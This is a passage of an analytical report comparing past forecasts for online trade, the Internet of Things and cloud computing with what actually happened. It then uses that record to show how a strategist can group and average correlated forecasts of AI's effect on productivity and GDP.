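| Forrester, 2011 | 2020 | $159.3 billion | $270.0 billion (Gartner) | 0.59 | Datamation |
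| IDC, 2012 | 2016 | Almost $100 billion | $82.6 billion (Gartner) | 1.2 | IDC |
| Gartner, February 2017 | 2020 | $232.3 billion | $270.0 billion | 0.86 | Gartner |
| Gartner, October 2017 | 2020 | $260.3 billion | $270.0 billion | 0.96 | Gartner |
| Gartner, September 2018 | 2020 | $240.3 billion | $270.0 billion | 0.89 | Gartner |
| Gartner, November 2019 | 2020 | $266.4 billion | $270.0 billion | 0.99 | Gartner |
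| Gartner, April 2021 | 2021 | $332.3 billion | $410.9 billion | 0.81 | Gartner |

Some of the later figures are approximate. The 2011 figure is an upper limit, taken from Gartner's count for 2012, when the market was larger. The $131 billion is an estimate Gartner made early in 2013, and the 2014 figure is based on steady growth from that amount to Gartner's $175 billion for 2015. The 2016 figure is Gartner's total for software, platform and infrastructure services, the closest match to IDC's categories.

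Eight of these forecasts looked about three or more years ahead. Three were roughly 15% or more too high, two were at least 14% too low, and three were within 5%. This record is incomplete, but it shows that technology forecasts do not always overshoot.

Forrester's largest error was in infrastructure services. It expected public infrastructure revenue to peak at $5.9 billion by 2014, after which falling prices would squeeze providers, according to GSA's *Cloud market will total £146bn by 2020, says Forrester* (2011). Gartner counted $59.2 billion for 2020, ten times as much. Falling prices shrink a market only if usage doesn't grow enough to offset them. If a provider cuts its price by 20% and customers then use 50% more, revenue rises by 20%. Forrester later raised its forecasts. Its *Public Cloud Market Will Grow To $236 Billion In 2020* puts platform revenue 45% higher than the firm had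 projected two years before. The new total of $236 billion was still 13% below Gartner's count for the whole market.

Gartner's errors had more to do with measurement. In February 2017 it expected growth to peak at 18% that year and then taper off. Excluding advertising, its figures imply growth of about 18% a year from 2016 to 2020, while spending actually grew about 20% a year. That difference explains less than half of the shortfall in the 2020 forecast. The rest arose because Gartner's count for 2016, a year that had already ended, was 8% too low. The errors for individual services were larger and partly cancelled each other out. For 2020, Gartner forecast $14.8 billion of spending on platform services and later counted $46.3 billion. It forecast $71.6 billion for infrastructure services and later counted $59.2 billion.

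Gartner may also have changed how it counted. In October 2017 it put that year's spending on infrastructure services at $34.7 billion, and eleven months later it put the same year at $23.6 billion. Later revisions were upward. In April 2021 Gartner forecast public cloud spending of $332.3 billion for that year. Its figure had risen to $396 billion by the time of CXOToday's *Global End-User Spending on Public Cloud Services Expected to Exceed $480 Billion*, and to $410.9 billion by April 2022. That last figure is 52% above the $270.0 billion for 2020. Gartner had forecast growth of 23%, so it probably widened its count as well as underestimating demand.

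By contrast, Gartner's April 2022 forecast of nearly $600 billion in spending for 2023 was slightly too high. Figures in Gartner (2024) imply about $500 billion, but they exclude business process services and cloud management, which earlier totals included. Adding about $74 billion for these, based on Gartner's earlier forecasts for 2022, makes the forecast about 5% too high.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

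IDC's *Global Public Cloud Spending to Surpass $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that spending will grow by more than 21% in 2026, which implies that it was roughly $830 billion in 2025, about twenty times IDC's figure for 2012. Spending on infrastructure services alone was $419 billion in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that it reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Synergy attributes the acceleration mainly to generative AI.

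Outsiders can check much of this spending against company accounts, which nobody could do for online trade in 2000. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of the infrastructure market, and all three publish their cloud revenue every quarter. Researchers still have to estimate the smaller providers' revenue and decide which services count, but the published figures limit how far off their totals can be.

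### Claims about jobs and GDP

IT companies also paid for studies of the cloud's effect on whole economies. EMC, which sold data storage, sponsored a report by the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a British consultancy. According to EMC's *Cloud Computing to Add 177.3 Billion per Year* (2010), the cloud would generate €177.3 billion a year by 2015 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom if companies continued to adopt it as expected. A second part, Cebr's *The Cloud Dividend* (2011), broke down the gains by industry. Silicon UK's *Cloud Jobs And Profits Could Shower The UK* puts the totals up to 2015 at €763 billion in benefits and 2.4 million jobs.

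Researchers can check only the condition in this claim against data, because they can count how much companies spent on the cloud. As with the internet, nobody knows what GDP and employment in 2015 would have been without the cloud. The five economies together produced more than €10 trillion that year, so the predicted gain was less than 2% of their output. Nobody could have isolated an effect of that size from national totals, especially while several of these countries were in a debt crisis.

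A later study for the European Commission estimated that the cloud could add €449 billion to the GDP of 28 EU countries over five years, or about €90 billion a year, and create 1.6 million jobs between 2008 and 2020. Cebr had expected twice the yearly gain from only five of those countries, and 50% more jobs in less time. The two studies cover different years and may define a job or a benefit differently, and no official count could show which was more accurate. The Commission describes the €449 billion as "revenue" added to GDP, though revenue and GDP are different measures.

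Microsoft commissioned IDC to produce the best-known forecast of cloud computing jobs. Microsoft (2012) announced that the cloud would create nearly 14 million jobs worldwide by 2015 and could produce $1.1 trillion a year in new revenue. IDC (2012) reasoned that innovation in IT allows innovation in business, which brings in revenue, which creates jobs. IDC calls this a premise and says other studies share it.

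The result depends on how much revenue each dollar of cloud spending is assumed to generate. In its September 2012 forecast, IDC expected spending on public cloud services to grow 26.4% a year from about $40 billion, reaching about $81 billion in 2015. Revenue of $1.1 trillion would then be nearly $14 for every dollar spent. No one can check that ratio against company accounts, because they do not record which sales a firm would have lost without the cloud.

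IDC also expected most of the jobs to appear in emerging markets because their workforces are large. But Gartner's 2010 forecast attributed about 92% of that year's cloud revenue to the United States, Western Europe and Japan, and Gartner saw no evidence that developing countries would leap ahead. IDC's distribution of jobs therefore matches the number of workers more closely than the use of cloud services. Cheap computing might help most where firms had little computing before, but that would be a further assumption.

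Similar studies followed for Microsoft, Salesforce and a European industry group, according to IDC (2020). The study for Salesforce, which sells business software online, predicts that the company's services alone will generate 4.2 million jobs and nearly $1.2 trillion of business revenue between 2019 and 2024. IDC defends these numbers as reasonable in a world economy with more than $200 trillion of business revenue a year. The predicted revenue averages $0.2 trillion a year, or about a thousandth of the world total. An effect that small is plausible, but nobody could detect it in world data. Running the model again after 2024 would not test the forecast either if the step from spending to revenue were still an assumption.

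### Why GDP figures do not settle it

As with online orders, much cloud spending replaces other spending, so even a perfect forecast of it would not measure the economic gain. Ben Pring, a Gartner analyst, told Information Age in 2009 that much of the growth was a transfer from traditional IT services. Gartner estimated in October 2017 that about 17% of revenue in the relevant IT markets had moved to the cloud by 2016. If a firm that spends $100,000 a year on its own computing switches to a cloud service that costs $70,000 a year, the cloud market grows by $70,000, but the economy gains the $30,000 that the firm can now use for something else.

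National accounts also treat bought and rented computing differently. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a server as investment, which is part of GDP, but they count rent for the same computing power as a business cost, which enters GDP only through the price of whatever the firm sells. The cloud provider's own servers still count as investment, but customers who share servers need fewer of them. Recorded investment can therefore fall while firms use just as much computing.

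Falling prices also make the growth of cloud computing hard to measure. If the price of computing falls by 20% and customers use 25% more, they spend the same amount as before. Statisticians will record the extra computing only if their price index captures the fall, which is difficult when providers keep replacing old services with better ones. The error affects total GDP mainly when households or foreign customers buy the service. When other businesses buy it, statisticians understate the provider's output and its customers' inputs by the same amount, so most of the error cancels out in total GDP, but they credit the customers' industries with productivity gains that the provider made.

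Comparing firms that moved to the cloud early with similar firms that moved late would avoid some of these difficulties, and could show whether the early movers grew faster or hired more people. But some of their growth would come at the expense of rivals, so their gains could not simply be added up to get the effect on the whole economy.

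## What do the three records have in common, and do they carry over to AI?

The table below lists fourteen forecasts for the internet, the Internet of Things and cloud computing, including the best-known ones and several that were more accurate. As before, a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high.

| Technology | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Ratio | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
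| Internet | Jupiter and Forrester, 1995: $2.3–3.1 billion of US online retail sales in 1998 | 3 years | Over $13 billion | About 0.2 | Size |
| Internet | New York University professor, 2000: US online retail sales 2.4 times as high by 2004 | 4 years | 2.6 times | 0.9 | Slight |
| Internet | BCG, 2000: $4.8 trillion of US trade between businesses in 2004 | 4 years | $1.82 trillion | 2.6 | Size |
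| Internet | Forrester, 2000: $2.7 trillion of the same trade, without private networks | 4 years | $0.28–1.82 trillion | 1.5–10 | Definition |
| Internet | Litan and Rivlin, 2001: 0.2–0.4 points a year of US productivity growth | 5 years | Unknown | None | Cannot be scored |
| Internet of Things | Ericsson, 2010: 50 billion devices in 2020 | 10 years | 21.7 billion | 2.3 | Timing, about 10 years |
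| Internet of Things | Machina, 2011: 12 billion devices in 2020 | 9 years | 11.7 billion | 1.0 | Slight |
| Internet of Things | Gartner, 2015: 20.8 billion devices in 2020 | 5 years | 11.7 billion | 1.8 | Timing, about 5 years |
| Internet of Things | McKinsey, 2015: $1.1–3.6 trillion of value in 2020 | 5 years | $0.74–1.6 trillion | 2.0 (midpoints) | Timing, in McKinsey's own judgement |
| Cloud | Merrill Lynch, 2008: $160 billion in 2011 | 3 years | Below $111 billion | Above 1.4 | Definition |
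| Cloud | IDC, 2008: $42 billion in 2012 | 4 years | Just over $40 billion | 1.0 | Slight |
| Cloud | Forrester, 2011: $159.3 billion in 2020 | 9 years | $270 billion | 0.6 | Size |
| Cloud | Gartner, 2017: $232.3 billion in 2020 | 3 years | $270 billion | 0.9 | Size, partly a change in the count |
| Cloud | Cebr, 2010: €177.3 billion a year of benefits in five countries by 2015 | 5 years | Unknown | None | Cannot be scored |

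Of the twelve forecasts with a known outcome, six were at least 40% too high, three were within 10% of the outcome, and three were too low by between 14% and about 80%. The fourteen forecasts are not a random sample, so these shares are not estimates of how likely a technology forecast is to be too high. But forecasts can miss in either direction, and a long horizon does not guarantee a large error. Machina's nine-year forecast was almost exactly right, while Merrill Lynch's three-year forecast was far off.

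The more consistent pattern is that outsiders could count orders, devices and spending, at least roughly, but nobody could measure what the economy gained from them, so both forecasts of that gain remain unscored. Forecasts of AI's contribution to GDP have the same problem.

Errors of size and errors of timing are often the same error. If a quantity keeps growing, a forecast that was too high will come true later, and the delay is

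years late = ln(forecast ÷ outcome) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

The number of IoT devices grew about 12% a year from 2020 to 2025, so Gartner's ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a delay of about five years, which matches what happened. The same delay produces a larger error when expected growth is faster. According to Datamation's *GartnerGroup projects worldwide B2B e-commerce market to soar to $7.29 trillion* (2000), Gartner expected online trade between businesses to grow fiftyfold in five years, or about 119% a year. At that rate, a one-year delay would have made the forecast more than twice the actual figure.

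Forecasters usually prefer to describe a miss as a delay. Multichannel Merchant's *B-to-B E-Commerce Projections Lowered* reports that when Gartner cut its 2004 forecast to $6.0 trillion, it also forecast $8.5 trillion for 2005. On that path, the $7.29 trillion it had originally forecast for 2004 would have arrived less than a year late. McKinsey likewise treated the value of the IoT as late rather than small.

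Definitions can matter more than either. According to InternetNews' *Higher Growth Rates Predicted for B2B E-Commerce*, BCG counted $671 billion of American online trade between businesses in 1998, of which only $92 billion took place over the internet. A reader who took the larger figure for internet trade would have started a forecast from a base about seven times too high.

### How forecasters have done in larger samples

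Researchers who scored hundreds of forecasts got very different success rates, mostly because they defined success differently. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, worked from about 300 forecasts and counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by up to three years, and a three-year forecast by about eleven months.

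About 38% of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, which Fye and colleagues could not explain.

Mullins, one of the co-authors, later repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She took 761 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead, and could determine the outcomes of 435. By the same 30% rule, 35% succeeded. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten.

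The subject of a forecast mattered more. About 19% of the forecasts about the economy succeeded (17 of 91), compared with 37% of those about technology and 39% of all non-economic forecasts. Forecasts of AI's economic impact depend on both technology and the economy, so a low success rate would not be surprising. But 53% of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, a relatively weak method in the study, and all 91 came from only eight documents. Forecasts in the same document share assumptions, so these provide less evidence than 91 independent forecasts would.

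Some forecasts in the table also get a different result under Mullins's rule than under the ratios. Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion devices fails because they had to arrive by 2023 and will probably take until about 2030. Forrester's cloud forecast was 41% too low, but with spending growing about 20% a year, the market reached the forecast level roughly three years early, just outside the 2.7 years allowed for a nine-year forecast.

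*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a much higher success rate with a more lenient test. The two US Army researchers collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, if it was sold commercially, or if it was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Information technologies averaged 0.87, and physical ones such as guns and vehicles averaged 0.65.

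This test measures whether a technology exists, not how many people use it or what they gain. A forecast that connected toasters would be available by 2020 would score 1, even though few people bought them. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because adoption depends on markets and competition as well as on the technology, but those conditions are most of what an economic forecast has to predict. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, so they scored a statement that a technology was possible as a firm prediction. Seven years later, in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they still considered such forecasts accurate enough to inform NATO's research decisions. That use is reasonable because research managers mainly need to know what will be possible.

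Forecasts of market growth are closer to forecasts of economic impact, and their record is worse. In the 1980s Conrad Berenson and Steven Schnaars reviewed twenty years of such forecasts and found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. They blamed forecasters for being enamoured of the technology and paying too little attention to its market.

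Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, doubts that anyone can learn much from such exercises. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he points out that most old forecasts are vague, give no probabilities and have no simple benchmark, such as an extrapolated trend, to compare them with. Without a benchmark, a high score may mean only that the questions were easy. He also does not accept the "uninformed guess" that Mullins used for comparison. The success rates are therefore most useful for comparing kinds of forecast within one study, such as economic and technological ones.

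### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser also notes that people who argue about whether long-range forecasting works mostly pick examples that suit them, either forecasts that look prescient or famous mistakes. The same habit affects technology forecasts, because a round number that proved far too high, such as 50 billion devices, makes a better story than IDC's accurate $42 billion.

A boom that nobody predicted is harder to find, because there is no forecast to score. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their study. They checked whether predicted technologies arrived, but not whether forecasters had missed technologies that did. An army that fails to foresee a weapon may suffer more than one that buys a weapon that doesn't work, and a firm can lose a market by failing to foresee a technology.

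Missed booms enter the record only when somebody has to publish a forecast every year. The International Energy Agency's annual solar power forecasts lagged behind actual growth for 15 years running, according to the management magazine strategy+business. The 1995 forecasts of online retail sales are a smaller example of a missed boom. If more technologies had regular forecasts from the start, the record would probably contain more underestimates.

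Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction. The internet, the Internet of Things and cloud computing all became large industries, and people rarely look back at forecasts for products that failed. Influencer Relations gives the example of Itanium, an Intel server processor for which IDC cut its sales forecasts repeatedly over four years. Forecasts for technologies that failed would have much higher ratios than most in the table.

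This second bias is less of a problem for AI, which many people and firms already use. Forecasters are trying to estimate how much AI will add to output, so other technologies that succeeded are a fair comparison. The first bias still applies, and it is a reason not to halve every AI forecast just because Ericsson's and Gartner's forecasts were about double the actual figures.

### Reasons to expect the same errors

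Many of the organisations that forecast the impact of earlier technologies now forecast AI's. McKinsey estimated the value of the Internet of Things and then of AI, Goldman Sachs forecast online trade and then AI's effect on productivity, and IDC has forecast cloud spending and AI revenue. Their customers have not changed much either. Influencer Relations argues that technology vendors have an "irresistible demand" for forecasts, and that analysts will keep supplying single, confident numbers until vendors stop asking for them.

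Firms are also reorganising slowly again. McKinsey found that 70% of manufacturers had not got beyond trials of the Internet of Things, and company reports on AI look similar. Goldman Sachs analysed calls with investors about the fourth quarter of 2025 by large American companies in the S&P 500 index (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). On those calls, 70% of management teams discussed AI, 10% put a number on its effect on a specific use and 1% put a number on its effect on earnings.

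Managers who gave numbers for specific tasks reported a median productivity gain of about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. That figure may overstate what a typical firm gains, because managers with disappointing results have little reason to publish them. It is also close to the savings found in the 2023 workplace studies that most task-based forecasts use, so it supports the forecasts' inputs for a few tasks but not for the whole economy.

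### Reasons to expect different ones

AI has spread quickly, although surveys differ on how far. Lichtenberg cites US Census Bureau data in which fewer than 20% of establishments use AI for any business function. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) cites an estimate of about 78% for November 2025. The 78% estimate is higher partly because it weights firms by their number of employees, and large firms tend to adopt first. Surveys also define AI differently. Neither number measures how much work people do with AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about a tenth of the work it could do.

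Users also need less new equipment for AI than they did for connected devices. A factory had to install sensors, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer they already have. Cloud computing spread in a similar way, and the largest error in forecasts for it was an underestimate.

AI is also improving within the forecast period. A smart meter installed in 2015 did much the same job in 2020, but AI models change every few months. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If that pace held for four years, the same computing power would do 81 times as much. A forecast that fixes AI's abilities at their 2023 level will probably underestimate them.

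Steady trends of this kind may also make AI's abilities easier to forecast than its economic effects. In a 2002 review described by Kott and Perconti, Richard Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts for computers and communications had come true by 2000, compared with fewer than half in other fields. He suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing getting better and cheaper. But those forecasts were about what technology would be able to do, while the productivity forecasts for the internet also had to predict what firms would gain from it.

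The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that none of the earlier technologies could do research. Carollo and colleagues believe AI tools are already speeding up research and development. Their examples are AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow; and AI programming tools that speed up work on AI itself. If AI makes ideas arrive much faster, growth could exceed anything in the internet's record. That feedback was weak in Korinek and colleagues' model, but the estimate can't be checked against earlier technologies.

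The earlier record therefore gives good reason to doubt that firms will reorganise quickly, and to check what a forecast's headline total includes. It is a poor guide to how capable AI will be in 2030, and it cannot put an upper limit on the gains if AI comes to do most research.

### AI's measured effects by late 2026

Carollo and colleagues conclude, from analysis done mostly in June 2026, that AI's effects on American productivity appear small so far. Productivity growth has picked up, but they attribute this mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and persistent effects are likely, and expect most of the transition to lie ahead. These views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

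AI has had a clearer effect on spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the boom in data centres. He finds that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of that extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American GDP. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, the total is about 0.6%.

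Goldman Sachs's economists similarly expected AI spending to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, again because firms import so much of the equipment.

Neither estimate tests a forecast of AI's contribution to productivity. Building data centres creates demand for construction workers and electrical equipment even if nobody ever uses the computers. Furman leaves productivity out of the calculation and describes the signs of an AI effect on it as "debatable and not large". In his model, if the building boom and the share price gains ended, the economy would lose roughly what it had gained from them, cutting growth by about half a point in the first year. A productivity gain would last as long as firms kept using the tools.

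The official productivity figures can be read in more than one way. CSIS's Philip Luck compares average growth of 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 with 2.4% since 2022, and optimists see the increase as an early return on new technology. But OECD figures for output per hour across the whole American economy show growth slowing from 2.2% in 2024 to a provisional 1.7% in 2025, the year when many people began to credit AI with a boom.

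Luck also argues that the increase came from slower growth in hours rather than faster growth in output. From 2022 to 2025, output grew about as fast as it had before the pandemic, while labour input grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose from about 3% to about 5% a year. Luck attributes the recent slowdown in hours to firms keeping more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then letting the surplus shrink. CSIS also cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. It grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%.

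AI would also slow growth in hours if it let firms produce the same output with fewer people. Luck therefore compared industries on six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of the measures predicted which industries cut back on labour or raised productivity faster, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict its later cutbacks. The industry data end in 2024, so they don't cover the later spread of AI agents.

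Other researchers have found a link between AI adoption and productivity. The OECD cites a 31-country study by Bick and colleagues, which found that productivity grew faster from 2022 to 2024 in industries where more firms had adopted AI, in both Europe and the United States. A survey of 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run. These results may differ from Luck's partly because they measure adoption instead of exposure, and an exposed industry may not have adopted any AI. But fast-growing industries may also adopt new tools sooner, which would produce Bick and colleagues' result even if AI had no effect.

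Productivity can also dip before it rises. When firms adopt AI, they first spend time on training and new ways of working, and official statistics miss much of that investment. The OECD mentions this pattern, known as the J-curve, as a reason why gains may not show yet. The explanation is plausible, but a lack of early gains also fits a technology that will never deliver much, so it cannot count as evidence for a high forecast.

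These figures are too noisy to separate the more cautious forecasts from one another. CBO expects AI to add 0.1 points a year, while American productivity growth fell by 0.5 points between 2024 and 2025. Goldman Sachs's 2023 house forecast expected no boost from AI before 2027, so it can hardly be tested yet. PwC's 2017 forecast is easier to test because most of its forecast period has passed.

### Where PwC's 2017 path would put output in 2026

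If PwC's 14% gain in world output by 2030 had come evenly from 2016, ten of the fourteen years would have passed by 2026, and output would be

1.14^(10 ÷ 14) = 1.098

times the baseline, or 9.8% higher. PwC's forecast for North America, 14.5%, gives 10.2%.

Nobody can observe the baseline, but a gain of that size is very hard to reconcile with the evidence. The North American path requires almost one extra point of growth a year. American productivity grew only 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019, so if working hours were unchanged, AI would have had to supply about three-quarters of productivity growth in the years before ChatGPT existed. Korinek and colleagues' estimates for mid-2026 also imply a far smaller gain. If AI can affect 14% of tasks, is used for 10% of that work and saves about a quarter of the cost, their formula gives a TFP gain of 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.25%. Even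 with extra investment, the GDP gain would be below 1%.

Steady growth is a weak assumption, however, because new technologies rarely spread at a constant pace, and PwC expected adoption to speed up. If the gain instead doubles at regular intervals until it reaches 14% in 2030, much less of it should be visible by now.

| Path to a 14% gain in 2030 | Gain by 2026 | Extra growth needed each year, 2027–2030 |
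|---|---|---|
| Even from 2016 | 9.8% | 0.9 points |
| Doubling every two years | 3.5% | 2.4 points |
| Doubling every year | 0.9% | 3.1 points |

Only the last path is close to the evidence for 2026. The small gains so far do not refute the 14%, but reaching it would take a much steeper climb than PwC described. Under Mullins's rule, a forecast made in 2017 for 2030 would still succeed if the gain arrived by late 2033. Even with that extra time, the world economy would need about 1.8 extra points of growth a year for seven years, starting from a gain of 0.9% at the end of 2026. That is more than Goldman Sachs's headline figure for American productivity during the boom.

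## How should a strategist weight AI impact forecasts?

Companies and finance ministries have to plan for AI before anyone can check most of the forecasts. Relying on one forecast means inheriting all its errors, while averaging every published figure counts some sources twice. A strategist can avoid both problems by converting the forecasts to one unit, grouping those that depend on one another, averaging within each group and then averaging the groups. The strategist should also estimate how many independent forecasts the result represents, which is usually far fewer than the number of publications.

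### One unit, then groups

This example uses percentage points of TFP growth a year, because most task-based studies report TFP. Labour productivity forecasts need converting. The World Bank does this by multiplying them by two-thirds, which turns Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points into about 1.0.

Converting a total gain into an annual rate requires both a start year and an end year. The MIT Stone Center spreads the 3.1% TFP gain in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario over six years to 2030, which gives 0.51 percentage points a year. Over the four years from 2026, the same gain is 0.76 points a year. Either choice is defensible, but a planner has to choose the start year the same way for every forecast. The example leaves these scenarios out because they have no probabilities.

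| Forecast | TFP points a year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | His own task formula and inputs |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Acemoglu's framework and his profitable share |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.425 (middle of 0.25–0.6) | Its own model of industries |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | Acemoglu's formula with different inputs |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.0 | Its own estimate of labour saved |
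| BIS | 1.5 | Goldman Sachs and a Brookings essay |

The simple average of the six forecasts is 0.64. A planner can drop the BIS figure without losing information, because it is borrowed and would equal Goldman's 1.0 if converted to TFP. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model share a framework and an input, so they count as one forecast, with an average of 0.11. The average of the four resulting figures (0.11, 0.425, 0.68 and 1.0) is 0.55.

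The two corrections partly cancel out. Dropping the BIS lowers the average to 0.47, and pooling the two lowest forecasts raises it to 0.55. Other reasonable choices give similar results.

| Treatment | Average |
|---|---|
| All six forecasts, equal weights | 0.64 |
| BIS dropped, no grouping | 0.47 |
| BIS dropped, Acemoglu and Penn Wharton pooled | 0.55 |
| BIS dropped, all three users of Acemoglu's formula pooled | 0.58 |
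| BIS dropped, Acemoglu and Penn Wharton pooled, newer forecasts included | 0.46 |

The last row replaces the OECD's range with its 2025 successor, which converts to a midpoint of 0.57. It pools the Bank of Canada's 0.4 with Aghion and Bunel, whose midpoints the bank used. It also adds CBO's 0.1 as a separate group, converted to 0.08 for the whole economy.

A planner who thinks a forecast rests on outdated evidence should correct the input without changing the forecast's weight. For example, putting the time savings that Merali measured in 2025 into Acemoglu's formula raises his forecast from 0.07 to 0.12 and the four-group average by less than 0.01.

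### How many forecasts do ten forecasts make?

Averaging works because forecasters' individual errors partly cancel out, but errors they share do not. Suppose each forecast's error has the same variance, and any two errors have correlation r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

variance of one forecast × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With independent forecasts, the variance of one forecast is simply divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of forecasts:

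effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. An eleventh adds less than 0.01. No matter how many forecasts the planner collects, together they are never worth more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called such upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) found it surprising enough to explain the intuition in a paper, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*

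The formula assumes that forecasts are unbiased, equally accurate and equally correlated, and that their errors are jointly normal. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) shows that some of these assumptions can be relaxed. For groups drawn at random from a larger pool, the formula for the error of the average holds if r is calculated from the average variance and average covariance, even if the errors are not normal. But the formula does not correct a bias that every forecaster shares, such as one from outdated workplace studies.

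Equal weights are the best choice only if every forecast's error overlaps equally with the others'. A copied forecast breaks this condition, so the planner groups forecasts before averaging them. If one of three forecasts copies another, a plain average gives their shared number two-thirds of the weight, while grouping the two gives it half.

Real forecasters make highly correlated errors. Diebold and colleagues used the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 to estimate error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for US growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five forecasters reduced mean squared error by only 13% to 16% for growth, compared with 28% to 34% for inflation. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to ten forecasters.

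Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 among economic models, and of 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine staff who forecast its advertising pages. These are correlations between the forecasts themselves, not their errors, so they arise partly because accurate forecasts track the same outcome. They also describe earlier research showing that a new expert adds most by lowering the group's average correlation. A strategist would therefore learn more from one forecast built on different evidence than from another version of the task formula.

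### The average and its margin of error

Nobody can yet measure how correlated the errors of AI forecasts are, because almost none of the forecasts have outcomes. A strategist has to assume a correlation, r, and see how much the choice matters. Correlation also makes forecasts look more certain than they are, because the differences between them reflect only the errors they don't share. The variance of one forecast's error is the observed variance between forecasts divided by 1 − r.

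The four groups' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.38 points. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, the standard deviation of one forecast's error is 0.38 ÷ √0.4, or about 0.60. Four such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, so the standard error of their average is 0.60 ÷ √1.4, or about 0.50.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of the four groups | Average and standard error |
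|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.55 ± 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.55 ± 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.55 ± 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.55 ± 0.78 |

A planner who treated all six original forecasts as independent would report 0.64 ± 0.22. Grouping the forecasts and using a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.55 ± 0.50. The average falls by about a seventh, but the standard error more than doubles, and the range within one standard error of the average covers nearly everything from Acemoglu's forecast to Goldman Sachs's. The errors are probably also lopsided. Forecasters multiply their inputs, so a result can be several times too low but cannot easily fall far below zero.

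### A small chance of explosive growth

None of the six forecasts allows for explosive growth. Proponents of that case forecast GDP, so including it requires converting from TFP to GDP. If capital earns a third of income, 0.55 points of TFP growth become about 0.83 points of GDP growth. The table combines this figure with either Anthropic's extreme scenario, which adds 7 points a year, or Epoch AI's 30% growth, which adds about 27.

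| Weight on the explosive case | Average if it adds 7 points | Average if it adds 27 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 3.4 |

At a 5% weight, the 27-point case supplies almost two-thirds of the average. This overstates its effect if growth reaches that rate only towards the end of the period. Still, the weight is a guess, and raising it from 1% to 5% changes the average more than all the grouping decisions combined.

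Forecasters do not agree on this probability either. In a 2024 review cited by Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Economists in the survey expected growth of only 3.5% by the late 2040s, even with rapid AI progress.

A planner should report the explosive case separately, with its own probability, instead of mixing it into the average. The median is more stable than the average because a 5% weight on the explosive case barely moves it. But the median alone would leave out the case that might matter most to a government or an insurer.

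### What the earlier technologies can correct

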